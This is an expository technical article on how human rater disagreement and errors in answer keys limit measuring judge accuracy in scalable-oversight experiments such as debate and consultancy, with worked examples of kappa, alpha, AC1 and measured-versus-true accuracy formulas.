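# Rater disagreement as a limit on measuring the accuracy of AI oversight

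## How oversight is scored against human labels

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. For example, a person may have to approve a program too long to read, or choose between two answers on a subject they never studied. Researchers look for procedures, called oversight protocols, that make such judgments more reliable. To test a protocol, they have a judge, either a person or a weaker model, follow it to give a verdict on each question in a set. They then count how often the verdicts match the answers they consider correct.

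People supply most of the reference answers used to score judges, directly or indirectly, and people make mistakes and disagree with one another. When a judge contradicts a reference answer, either may be wrong. How often the reference answers are wrong, and on which questions, limits how well an experimenter can measure a judge's accuracy or tell which of two protocols works better.

A reference label is the answer an experimenter treats as correct for an item, and the answer key is the full set of reference labels. Raters are the people whose labels go into the key. A judge's true accuracy, p, is the share of items the judge gets right, while measured accuracy, M, is the share on which the judge matches the reference label. Label accuracy, q, is the probability that a reference label is correct. The experimenter wants to know p but observes M. The two are equal if the key is perfect, but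 errors in the key can push M below p, or above it if the judge and raters make the same mistakes.

### Debate, consultancy and critique

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so the honest side tends to win. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge. In the original form, the expert is randomly assigned the wrong answer half the time, which imitates a persuasive but unreliable adviser.

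In critique, a model writes out the flaws it finds in a proposed answer to a question, and the judge considers those comments when assessing the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws.

The rule for assigning sides affects the score. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with open consultancy, in which the model argues for an answer it produced. If sides are assigned at random, a judge who believes every consultant will be right half the time. Under open consultancy, the same judge will be right as often as the consultant, so the judge can score very well without checking anything.

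Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to judge accuracy as a measure partly for this reason. They propose the agent score difference instead. This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent argues for it, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent argues for that one. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A high value means that agents do better under the protocol by being honest. But computing the difference requires knowing which answer is true, so it depends on the answer key just as accuracy does.

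### Where reference labels come from

When correctness can be tested mechanically, a computer can supply the label. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before, and a test suite runs a program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Elasky and colleagues used a test suite for programming problems and checked answers to visual logic puzzles for an exact match with a hidden solution. Mechanical labels can still be wrong if the tests are poor. The programming dataset they used, CodeContests+, is a repaired version of an older one, with new tests that accept fewer wrong programs and reject fewer correct ones.

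An experimenter can also plant the error. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The label "this code contains this bug" is then almost guaranteed to be correct. But it covers only the planted bug, so a critic who reports a different real bug gets no credit from it. The planted bugs in this study were also more severe on average than natural ones, and harder for people to spot.

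Labels can also come from a single expert or from whoever wrote the question. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know. The accuracy of such labels depends on how well the question writers understand the subject. Expert labels are harder to produce when the expert has to find the exact error in a long chain of reasoning. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason most oversight experiments use only a right-or-wrong label for the whole solution.

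Many researchers ask several raters to label each item and use the most common answer as the correct one. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people scored each turn of a conversation, and the most frequent score became the label. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. On some of the others, the label had only two of the five votes but was treated the same as a unanimous one.

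The remaining option is adjudication, which settles a disputed label by discussion or by a more senior rater. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about cancer patients' files, and a senior haematologist decided wherever the two did not directly agree. The study dropped questions on which both annotators abstained, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians discussed cases where their severity scores differed by more than one point, and the researchers averaged the scores in the few cases where discussion did not resolve the disagreement. Adjudication leaves one answer per item, so readers cannot tell which labels were contested unless the researchers also publish the original votes.

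### Why experimenters prefer mathematics and code

Researchers often study oversight using mathematics and code, largely because answers can be checked mechanically. McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because its evaluation is "crisp", and Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic so that they could check a judge's verdicts against ground truth. An essay can't be checked this way because its quality depends on what readers think of it, and readers differ. Moral questions are even harder to score, since people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about what someone ought to have done.

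Medical advice falls in between, because some of it is plainly right or wrong but much of it depends on clinical judgment. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by doctors on whether AI answers to health questions met stated criteria. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, even though only two doctors judged the typical case.

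Even within one subject area, rater agreement depends on the question. In the code study, contractors agreed fairly well on whether a critique had caught the planted bug, because they had a description of the specific bug to look for. They agreed much less on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks, and they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall.

Results from tasks where labels are easy to get may not apply to the hard cases for oversight, which are likely to include many with no mechanical test. Elasky and colleagues say they have not shown that their result carries over to such areas.

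### Slips, thresholds and questions with no single answer

Raters disagree for at least three reasons, and an experimenter who sees only the labels cannot tell which one caused a given disagreement. A three-to-one split among four raters looks the same whatever the reason.

The simplest reason raters disagree is that one of them slips, by misreading the item, misunderstanding the instructions or pressing the wrong key. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to isolate these slips. Four raters judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained every label in writing. At least a month later, the same raters saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and marked which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if the raters who had given it rejected all their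 own explanations for it.

In one pair of sentences, the first gave the price of a newspaper insert as possibly "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and the second put it at up to five dollars. One rater labeled this an implication, one a contradiction, and two "neither". When the raters reviewed their answers, the first two withdrew theirs. Across the whole set, raters did not stand by about 11% of their explanations. After the researchers removed the labels that raters no longer stood by, the average item still had 1.5 different labels, down from about 1.8. Mistakes therefore explained only part of the disagreement, at least in this set, which the researchers had drawn from sentences that people were already known to disagree about.

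Raters can also apply the same standard with different thresholds. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of the remark "You're being ridiculous", which one rater always calls offensive and another never does. Neither has made a slip, since each would defend the answer later. The effect of thresholds varies by task. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four raters scored the same 168 images against a rubric, and their average scores ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. In the medical data, however, consistent differences in leniency between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The doctor and the criterion together left 81.8% of the variation unexplained, which Borgohain and Mariathas attribute to doctors reacting differently to particular cases and to the same doctor varying from one occasion to the next. That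 reading seems too strong, because their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder must also include differences in answer quality that the doctors agreed on.

Some items have no single right answer. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", whose grammar does not settle whether the bird or the cage can talk. For such items, *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge medical urgency, lets raters choose a label between two neighbouring levels of its four-level scale when both are clinically reasonable. A rater who does so is not counted as disagreeing with one who chose either level.

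Some items seem to have no single correct answer only because the question omits something. In the medical data, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, whereas genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Better-written questions could give some of these items a single answer, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

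Collecting more labels helps with only some kinds of disagreement. If slips are independent, extra raters outvote them. When raters apply different thresholds, extra raters pull the label towards the typical rater's threshold but don't remove the difference. On an item with no single right answer, a larger panel gives a better estimate of which answer is more popular, which may not be what the experimenter wanted to know.

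### A fact, or the verdict of a population

Whether the majority label is correct depends on what the label is meant to represent. If it represents the verdict most of a population of raters would give, such as whether most adults would find a remark offensive, the majority is right by definition. If it represents a fact, such as whether a program has a particular bug, the majority can be wrong, and a larger panel may only make the wrong answer look more certain.

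Agreement among raters does not reveal shared errors, meaning mistakes that fall on the same items. Michael and colleagues, for example, used reading-comprehension questions from a hard subset of QuALITY, a collection of questions about long stories. On each question in that subset, most of the five people who had only 45 seconds with the story chose a wrong answer, while everyone with unlimited time chose the right one. An answer key built from the hurried majority would have been wrong on every question.

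A panel can miss the population target because of who happens to be sampled. Suppose that 60% of a population would call a certain remark offensive. The population's verdict is then "offensive", but a panel of five people drawn at random reaches that verdict only about 68% of the time, even if nobody slips. So q can be below one for either target, because of random sampling for the population target and because of false beliefs and slips for the other.

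### Three meanings of "ceiling"

Researchers often describe disagreement among raters as a "ceiling" on how well a judge can do. This can mean a limit on the judge's agreement with one rater, on its agreement with a label built from many raters, or on what anyone can find out about its true accuracy.

Agreement with one rater has a limit because a judge cannot predict that rater's slips and may not share that rater's threshold. Combining raters cancels some of these differences, so the limit on agreement with an average or majority label is usually higher. The noise ceiling, strictly defined, is the highest score that a perfect judge could expect against a given noisy reference. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports two such limits. One comes from comparing a typical rater with the consensus of the others, and the other from a hypothetical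 model that reproduces the underlying average opinion with no noise of its own. A model can score as well as the typical rater and still have room to improve.

A model judge can agree much more with the raters' majority label than with any individual rater. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, the judge's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.53 and 0.58 against each of the four raters and 0.73 against their majority label, which was higher than the kappa between any two raters. Agreement between pairs of raters does not cap a judge's agreement with the majority label, because the majority label is less noisy than any one rater's labels.

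Neither number limits how accurate a judge can be, since a judge may be correct on every item and still disagree with raters who make mistakes. Disagreement limits how well the experimenter can measure that accuracy, because they have to infer p from M without knowing q or whether the judge and raters err on the same items. Borgohain and Mariathas write that physician disagreement "sets a structural ceiling on performance", and they cite the finding that a model grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. That finding is evidence about agreement with individual doctors, and doesn't show whether the grader was right less often than the doctors, equally often, or more often.

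### A running example

In a hypothetical comparison, one judge works under protocol A and another under protocol B, and both answer the same long list of questions. Each question has two possible answers, one of which is factually correct. The judge's true accuracy is 84% under A and 78% under B, so A is better by six percentage points. Each rater who supplies labels is right 85% of the time.

An experimenter running this comparison would not know any of those three percentages. They would see only the measured accuracy of each protocol, and would have to decide from those two figures whether A beats B and by how much. The answer depends on two things the set-up doesn't specify: how many raters produced each reference label, and whether the raters make mistakes on the same questions as each other and as the judges.

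## Measuring agreement between raters: kappa, alpha and what they miss

Because experimenters cannot observe label accuracy, many studies report how often raters agree as evidence that their reference labels are sound. The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, averaged over all items. If three raters label an item yes, yes and no, one of the three pairs agrees.

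Raters can have a high rate of agreement without telling the items apart at all. The teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes two observers who agree on 68% of subjects only because both favour the same categories. Their ratings are statistically independent, so knowing one observer's rating of a subject does not help predict the other's.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this, and other statisticians have since extended it in many directions, which Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) review in *Beyond kappa*. The formula is

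kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *Kappa*, give an example in which two raters sort 150 uses of the word "okay" into acceptances and acknowledgements:

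| | Rater 2: acceptance | Rater 2: acknowledgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: acceptance | 70 | 25 | 95 |
| Rater 1: acknowledgement | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Total | 70 | 80 | 150 |

The raters agree on 70 + 55 = 125 of the 150 items, so observed agreement is 0.833. Rater 1 labels 95 items "acceptance" and rater 2 labels 70, so both would choose it by chance on 0.633 × 0.467 = 0.296 of the items. The same calculation for "acknowledgement" gives 0.196, and the unrounded values add up to a chance agreement of 0.491. Kappa is then (0.833 − 0.491) / (1 − 0.491), or 0.672.

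Scott's pi, an older measure, differs from Cohen's kappa only in how it calculates chance agreement. It pools both raters' labels, then squares each category's share and adds the results, whereas Cohen's kappa multiplies the two raters' separate shares. Here 165 of the 300 labels are "acceptance", so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 and pi is 0.663. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, to more than two raters, using the average share of agreeing pairs as observed agreement.

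Di Eugenio and Glass compare this table with a second one that has the same 125 agreements but splits the 25 disagreements 15 to 10 instead of 25 to 0. The pooled shares are the same, so Scott's pi is still 0.663, while Cohen's kappa falls slightly, to 0.664. Oddly, Cohen's kappa is higher in the first table because rater 1 answers "acceptance" more readily than rater 2. Raters with different habits would match less often by chance, so the same observed agreement is further above the chance level.

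### Krippendorff's alpha and the choice of distance

Kappa in its basic form counts every disagreement equally, which is a poor fit for an ordered scale. It also assumes that both raters labelled everything. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out a measure for any number of raters that allows for gaps in the data and for degrees of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

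Both disagreements are average distances between pairs of labels, and the researcher chooses how to measure distance. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they do not. For a numerical scale, it is the squared difference, so labels two steps apart count four times as much as labels one step apart.

Suppose that three raters score four answers for the severity of their errors, from 1 to 3, and that rater 2 skips answer D:

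| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | (missing) | 3 |

To calculate observed disagreement, we add up the distances between all pairs of labels on each answer, counting each pair in both orders, and divide each answer's sum by one less than its number of labels. This division makes each label count once, however many raters scored the answer. Answers A and C contribute nothing. On B, two pairs differ by one step, which gives 4 / 2 = 2. On D, one pair differs by one step, which gives 2 / 1 = 2. Dividing the total of 4 by the eleven labels gives an observed disagreement of 0.364.

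Expected disagreement is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole table, whichever answers they belong to. The table has four 1s, three 2s and four 3s, so its 11 labels form 11 × 10 = 110 ordered pairs. Of these, 48 are one step apart, with distance 1, and 32 are two steps apart, with distance 4. The distances sum to 176, so expected disagreement is 176 / 110 = 1.6 and alpha is 1 − 0.364 / 1.6, or 0.77.

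If alpha treats the scores as unordered categories, the same labels give only 0.50, because near misses then count as much as any other mismatch. If rater 1 had scored answer D as 1 instead of 2, making that disagreement two steps wide, the unordered alpha would drop only from 0.50 to 0.47, while the alpha for the numerical scale would drop from 0.77 to 0.49.

In Krippendorff's illustration of alpha, four observers label twelve items, and 7 of the 48 labels are missing. One item has only one label, which is left out because there is nothing to compare it with. The same labels give an alpha of 0.743 if they are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers on an evenly spaced scale.

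A researcher can also design a distance for one particular task. *AcuityBench* does this for urgency ratings, where doctors could pick a boundary label naming two neighbouring levels. The distance between two labels is the smallest squared gap between a level named by one and a level named by the other. A boundary label is therefore at distance 0 from both of its levels, although those levels are at distance 1 from each other. As a result, the measure counts less disagreement when doctors use boundary labels more often.

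The study used the same distance to sort its cases, calling a case ambiguous if the average distance between pairs of doctors was above 0.75 and a consensus otherwise. If three doctors would send a patient to the emergency department now and two would have the patient see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, six of the ten pairs differ by one level, so the average is 0.6 and the case counts as a consensus. If four doctors choose the emergency department and the fifth would have the patient wait weeks, the average is 1.6 and the case is ambiguous. This is defensible for patient safety, since a gap of two levels is more alarming than a gap of one. But a case can count as a consensus without nearly all the doctors choosing the same level.

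Alpha was 0.545 across all 667 cases that doctors rated, 0.863 across the 450 consensus cases and 0.041 across the 217 ambiguous ones. The researchers separated the cases by how much the doctors disagreed, which guaranteed a wide gap between the last two figures, so the 0.863 is not independent evidence that the consensus labels are good.

### When one label dominates

Guggenmoos-Holzmann reports the results of one clinician reading the same 100 ultrasound scans twice. The clinician called 13 scans positive both times and 75 negative both times, so observed agreement is 0.88, higher than for the word "okay". Yet kappa is lower, at 0.61. Because about four fifths of the readings were negative, the two sets would match on 69% of scans by chance, so agreement could exceed chance by at most 31 percentage points.

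Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in 1990, and it becomes severe as one label's share approaches 100%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Three raters compared pairs of sentences and decided whether one of them claimed more than the evidence supported. In 55 pairs, the only change was to more formal wording, so the right answer was nearly always "same". The raters' observed agreement on these pairs was 0.976, but their Fleiss' kappa was 0.324. The published figures seem to imply that only 3 of the 165 labels were anything other than "same". Chance agreement would then be about 0.964, and kappa is the share of the remaining 0.036 that the raters achieved.

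The low kappa came from the make-up of the subset and does not show that the raters were unreliable. Chen and colleagues had mixed the 55 pairs in with others where the claim did change, so a rater could not safely answer "same" every time. Over all 478 pairs, the same three raters had an observed agreement of 0.852 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.776. The researchers had foreseen the problem and set their minimum for usable data at an observed agreement of 0.75, because a minimum on kappa would have excluded some of their cleanest items. Observed agreement has the opposite weakness, because raters who answered "same" to everything without reading would have agreed perfectly.

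Kilem Gwet proposed a measure, AC1, with a different chance term. Chance agreement is the sum of π(1 − π) over all labels, divided by K − 1, where K is the number of labels and π is the average share of raters' choices that went to each label. With two labels, that is 2π(1 − π), which is largest when the labels are balanced and approaches zero as nearly all choices go to one label. For the ultrasound scans, AC1 is 0.83, compared with a kappa of 0.61. For the formal-wording pairs, it is about 0.975, almost the same as observed agreement.

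Critics object that Gwet's term for chance agreement can be too small. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) explains that it cannot exceed 0.5, even if some raters label completely at random. Suppose two raters ignore the items and each answer "negative" at random 95% of the time. They will match on 90.5% of items. Their kappa is 0, as it should be for labels unrelated to the items, but their AC1 is about 0.90. A review of methods for radiology, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025), adds that AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values, so researchers cannot interpret them with the verbal scales used for kappa. When one label dominates, publishing the whole table of counts is more informative than picking a coefficient.

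### Bands and thresholds

The best-known verbal scale for kappa is by Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives its bands as poor for a kappa of 0 or less, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha are stricter. In his 2004 textbook, quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, he wrote that it is customary to require at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit where tentative conclusions are acceptable.

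*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 threshold to a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by social scientists. He had noticed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. He added the condition that the disagreement had to be random noise. Language technology researchers later adopted the threshold for kappa and used it for a different purpose, building and testing classifiers, mostly without checking this condition.

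Small choices of method can also determine whether a dataset meets a threshold for agreement. The labels for "okay" meet the 0.667 threshold by Cohen's formula, at 0.672, but fall just below it by Scott's, at 0.663. Krippendorff's twelve items meet the 0.8 threshold when their categories are treated as ranks, but not when they are treated as unordered.

### From agreement to label accuracy

These statistics measure agreement rather than accuracy, although people have long read them as measures of accuracy. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) quote the manual for a well-known scheme for labelling telephone conversations, which describes kappa as a way to "assess labelling accuracy". Kappa can do this under strong assumptions.

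Suppose that each question has two possible answers, each correct half the time, and that every rater is right with probability q. Suppose also that the raters err independently of each other, and as often on one answer as on the other. Two raters agree if both are right, which has probability q², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)², since there is only one wrong answer to give. Therefore

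observed agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Chance agreement is one half because the labels are balanced. Putting both into the formula for kappa gives

kappa = 2q² + 2(1 − q)² − 1 = (2q − 1)²

In the running example, q is 0.85. Two raters are both right on 72.25% of the questions and both wrong on 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5%, and kappa is 0.7² = 0.49. A kappa of 0.49 is only moderate agreement on the Landis and Koch scale and well below Krippendorff's lowest limit, even though each rater is right on 85% of the questions.

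An experimenter who knows kappa can work backwards to label accuracy, since q = (1 + √kappa) / 2. A kappa of 0.667 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%, and 0.8 to about 95%. Raters who were wrong that often would produce the same kappa, so the experimenter has to assume that raters do better than guessing. These figures are for a single rater's labels, and a majority label can be more accurate.

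The conversion assumes that the raters are equally skilled and, for kappa, that both answers are equally common. If the raters differ in skill, the result is a kind of average. One rater who is right 95% of the time and another who is right about 77% of the time agree on 74.5% of questions, the same as two raters with q = 0.85. If one answer is correct on 95% of questions instead of half, two raters with q = 0.85 still agree on 74.5% of them, but their kappa falls from 0.49 to about 0.15. Converting that kappa to label accuracy as if the answers were balanced would give about 70%. Observed agreement is the safer starting point here, because its formula does not depend on how common each answer is, as long as raters err equally often on both.

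### Raters who err together

The assumption most likely to fail is that raters make errors independently, and when it fails, labels usually look more accurate than they are. Take 100 questions from the running example, with each rater wrong on 15. If the errors are independent, both raters will be wrong on about two questions. Now suppose that both raters get the same ten misleading questions wrong, and each makes five separate mistakes. They disagree on only ten questions, so observed agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.8. The conversion gives a label accuracy of about 95%, but the true accuracy is still 85%. Among the 90 labels on which the raters agree, ten are wrong. If they shared all fifteen mistakes, they would agree on everything and kappa would be 1.

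In principle, the conversion can also slightly underestimate accuracy. If the two raters never made mistakes on the same question, they would agree on 70% of questions and the conversion would give about 82%. But people who read the same text, follow the same instructions and have similar training are more likely to make mistakes on the same questions, as the hurried readers of the QuALITY stories did.

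Shared habits could have the same effect as misleading questions. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only surface features of two answers, such as length, punctuation and character patterns, which do not show whether an answer is correct. The predictors reproduced 67.4% of human votes on MT-Bench, a set of questions on which people chose between two models' answers. The researchers suggest that voters may have shared a preference for longer answers, but they could not confirm this. Longer answers may also often have been better. If the preference had nothing to do with quality, it would raise agreement among voters without making their votes more accurate.

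In one part of the same study, raters agreed with each other but often not with the label the experimenters had planned. In 45 pairs, a model had rewritten a single observation as a general fact, which should have made the claim stronger. The three raters' observed agreement on these pairs was 0.852, in line with the rest of the data, but the majority gave the intended answer on only 26 of them. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model had often failed to change the claim. That is plausible, but the figures would be the same if all three raters had overlooked a subtle change.

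### Why no threshold certifies an answer key

Reidsma and Carletta tested the 0.8 rule by simulation, so that they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with a feature and one of five true labels, and then corrupted the labels to imitate a human rater. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and scored it on the remaining 1,000 items against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of error, covering kappas from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the relationship between feature and label.

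When the simulated rater made random mistakes, the network was largely unaffected by them, even at very low kappas, and was more accurate than its measured score. When the rater instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. At low kappas, its measured accuracy was then higher than its true accuracy because it reproduced the rater's mistakes. The kappa at which this inflation began depended on the strength of the underlying relationship. With a very strong relationship, inflation appeared only below about 0.55, but with a weak one it could appear even above 0.8, so no single cut-off would have separated the datasets with inflated accuracy from the rest.

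The network could easily pick up the habit because it had trained on the same rater's labels. A judge in an oversight experiment usually hasn't seen the answer key, so it would have to share the raters' habits for some other reason. The point about thresholds still holds, because one dataset can contain harmless noise and another with the same kappa can contain a consistent bias.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreement has a pattern, though a negative result does not rule one out. The test doesn't work with only two labels, because raters who disagree must then have given opposite ones, but the number of disagreements in each direction can still reveal a pattern. In the first table for "okay", which had the higher Cohen's kappa, all 25 disagreements ran in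 the same direction, a clear sign that the raters had different habits.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model of how people label. They divide items into easy ones, on which all raters agree, and hard ones, on which each rater in effect flips a coin. As evidence for the coin flips, they cite their own work on metaphor, in which raters withdrew some of their labels when they returned to them after four to eight weeks. If the labels are balanced, kappa in this model estimates the share of easy items.

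In their main example, two raters agree on 900 of 1,000 items, for a kappa of 0.8. This implies about 200 hard items on which the raters guessed, disagreeing on 100 and matching by luck on roughly 100 more. Even if the researcher keeps only the 900 agreed items, about 11% of the labels come from coin flips. Allowing for sampling error, the share could be as high as 13.8% at 95% confidence. To be equally confident that no more than 5% of the agreed labels came from coin flips, the researcher could tolerate only 33 disagreements among the 1,000 items, which means a kappa of 0.93.

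Labels can also be good when kappa is low. If five raters are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa would most likely be about 0.64, below the usual limit. But five coin flips all match only once in 16 attempts, so raters agreed by chance on few of the unanimous items, and no more than 5% of those items are noise at the same level of confidence. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) conclude that high agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for a reliable set of test items, and Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, say the same of agreement measures and the quality of a labelled collection. The 2009 paper proposes testing only on items where all raters agree and publishing an estimate of the remaining noise. This leaves out the hard items, which may be the ones an oversight experiment most needs. It also assumes that unanimous raters are right unless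 they agreed by chance, so it can't detect errors caused by a misleading question that fools everyone.

The two models of rater error imply different accuracies for the same data. In the running example, two raters agree on 74.5% of questions, with a kappa of 0.49. If every question is equally difficult, as the conversion assumes, each rater is right 85% of the time. If instead 49% of the questions are easy and the raters flip coins on the rest, agreement and kappa are the same, but each rater is right only 74.5% of the time.

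## Theory: how errors in the reference labels limit measured accuracy

An experimenter who knew the label accuracy could predict what a judge of any given skill would score. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the judge is right with probability p and the label with probability q, and that the judge's errors are independent of the label's. The judge matches the label, as two raters match each other, if both are right, which has probability pq, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Therefore

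M = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

In the running example, suppose a single rater labels each question. Under protocol A, the judge is right on 84 of 100 questions. The label is also right on about 71.4 of these, and judge and label are both wrong on about 2.4 of the other 16. They therefore agree on about 73.8 questions, which gives a measured accuracy of 73.8%. Under protocol B, a true accuracy of 78% becomes a measured accuracy of 69.6%.

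Another way to write the formula is M = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p, which makes the extremes easier to see. A judge who guesses scores 50% regardless of label accuracy. A perfect judge scores q, here 85%, and loses points only where the label is wrong.

The ceiling on measured accuracy is therefore the accuracy of the labels, not the rate at which raters agree. Two raters in the example agree on 74.5% of questions. The formula gives the same score for a judge who is as accurate as a rater, and a higher score for a more accurate judge.

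*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for any number of possible answers. The highest expected score is q, and only a perfect judge reaches it. The proof assumes that the chance of each labelling error depends only on the true answer, and that the right label is more common than any particular wrong one. The result can therefore hold even when most labels are wrong. For example, if a question has four possible answers, and raters choose the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, a perfect judge scores 40% and every other judge scores less.

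Their theorem allows raters to make more mistakes when one answer is correct than when another is, but the simple formula for M can then fail. Suppose that half of a set of programs contain a bug, and that raters miss 25% of the bugs but report a bug in only 5% of the sound programs. Label accuracy is still 85%. Two judges with the same true accuracy of 84% can then score differently against these labels. One who is right on every sound program and 68% of the faulty ones scores 77.0%, because this judge's mistakes are all on faulty programs, where raters make most of theirs. One who is right on every faulty program and 68% of the sound ones scores 70.6%.

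### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, judge and label can both be wrong and still differ. If there are k answers and the wrong labels spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong ones, a mistaken judge matches a mistaken label only once in k − 1 times:

M = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (k − 1)

On questions with four possible answers, the judges in the running example score 72.2% and 67.4%, slightly less than on two-way questions, because they match fewer wrong labels by chance. A perfect judge still scores 85%.

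Wrong answers in real tests are rarely equally plausible. If each question has one plausible wrong answer, and every mistaken judge and rater chooses it, the formula for two-way questions applies again, however many other answers are available.

### When judge and raters make the same mistakes

The same questions can mislead both judges and raters, so their errors may not be independent. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) warns that when language models supply both the labels and the verdicts, their errors can depend on each other in any way, because models share training texts, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment methods.

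On two-way questions, a judge can gain or lose points unfairly only where the label is wrong. Giving the same wrong answer as the label there earns a point that the judge does not deserve, and giving the right answer loses one that the judge does. If r is the share of wrongly labelled questions on which the judge repeats the label's mistake, then

M = p + (1 − q)(2r − 1)

This holds whether or not the errors are independent. Independence is the special case in which the judge is wrong as often on wrongly labelled questions as on any others, so that r = 1 − p. For a judge with a true accuracy of 84%, scored on 100 questions of which 15 have wrong labels, the results are:

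| Wrong labels that the judge repeats | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2.4 (independent errors) | 73.8% |
| 7.5 | 84% |
| 15 | 99% |

Measured accuracy is too low if the judge repeats fewer than half of the wrong labels and too high if the judge repeats more than half. It can therefore be too low even when the judge and the labels share more errors than they would by chance.

True accuracy can differ from measured accuracy by at most 1 − q, in either direction. Suppose a judge scores 82% on 100 questions and q is 85%, so fifteen of the reference labels are wrong. If the judge gave the same wrong answer as all fifteen, only 67 of its 82 matches were right, and its true accuracy is 67%. If it matched none of the fifteen, all 82 matches were right and so were its answers to the mislabelled questions, and its true accuracy is 97%. Neither the score alone nor a larger set of questions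 can narrow this range.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older one that also makes mistakes. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds on the new test's error rates when nobody knows how the two tests' errors are related. Obradović applies them to a rapid Covid test whose makers had compared it with PCR, a laboratory test that misses some infections. The rapid test was negative for 15.4% of the people whom PCR found to be infected. If PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections, more than the published 15.4%. The upper figure applies if it missed every infection that PCR missed.

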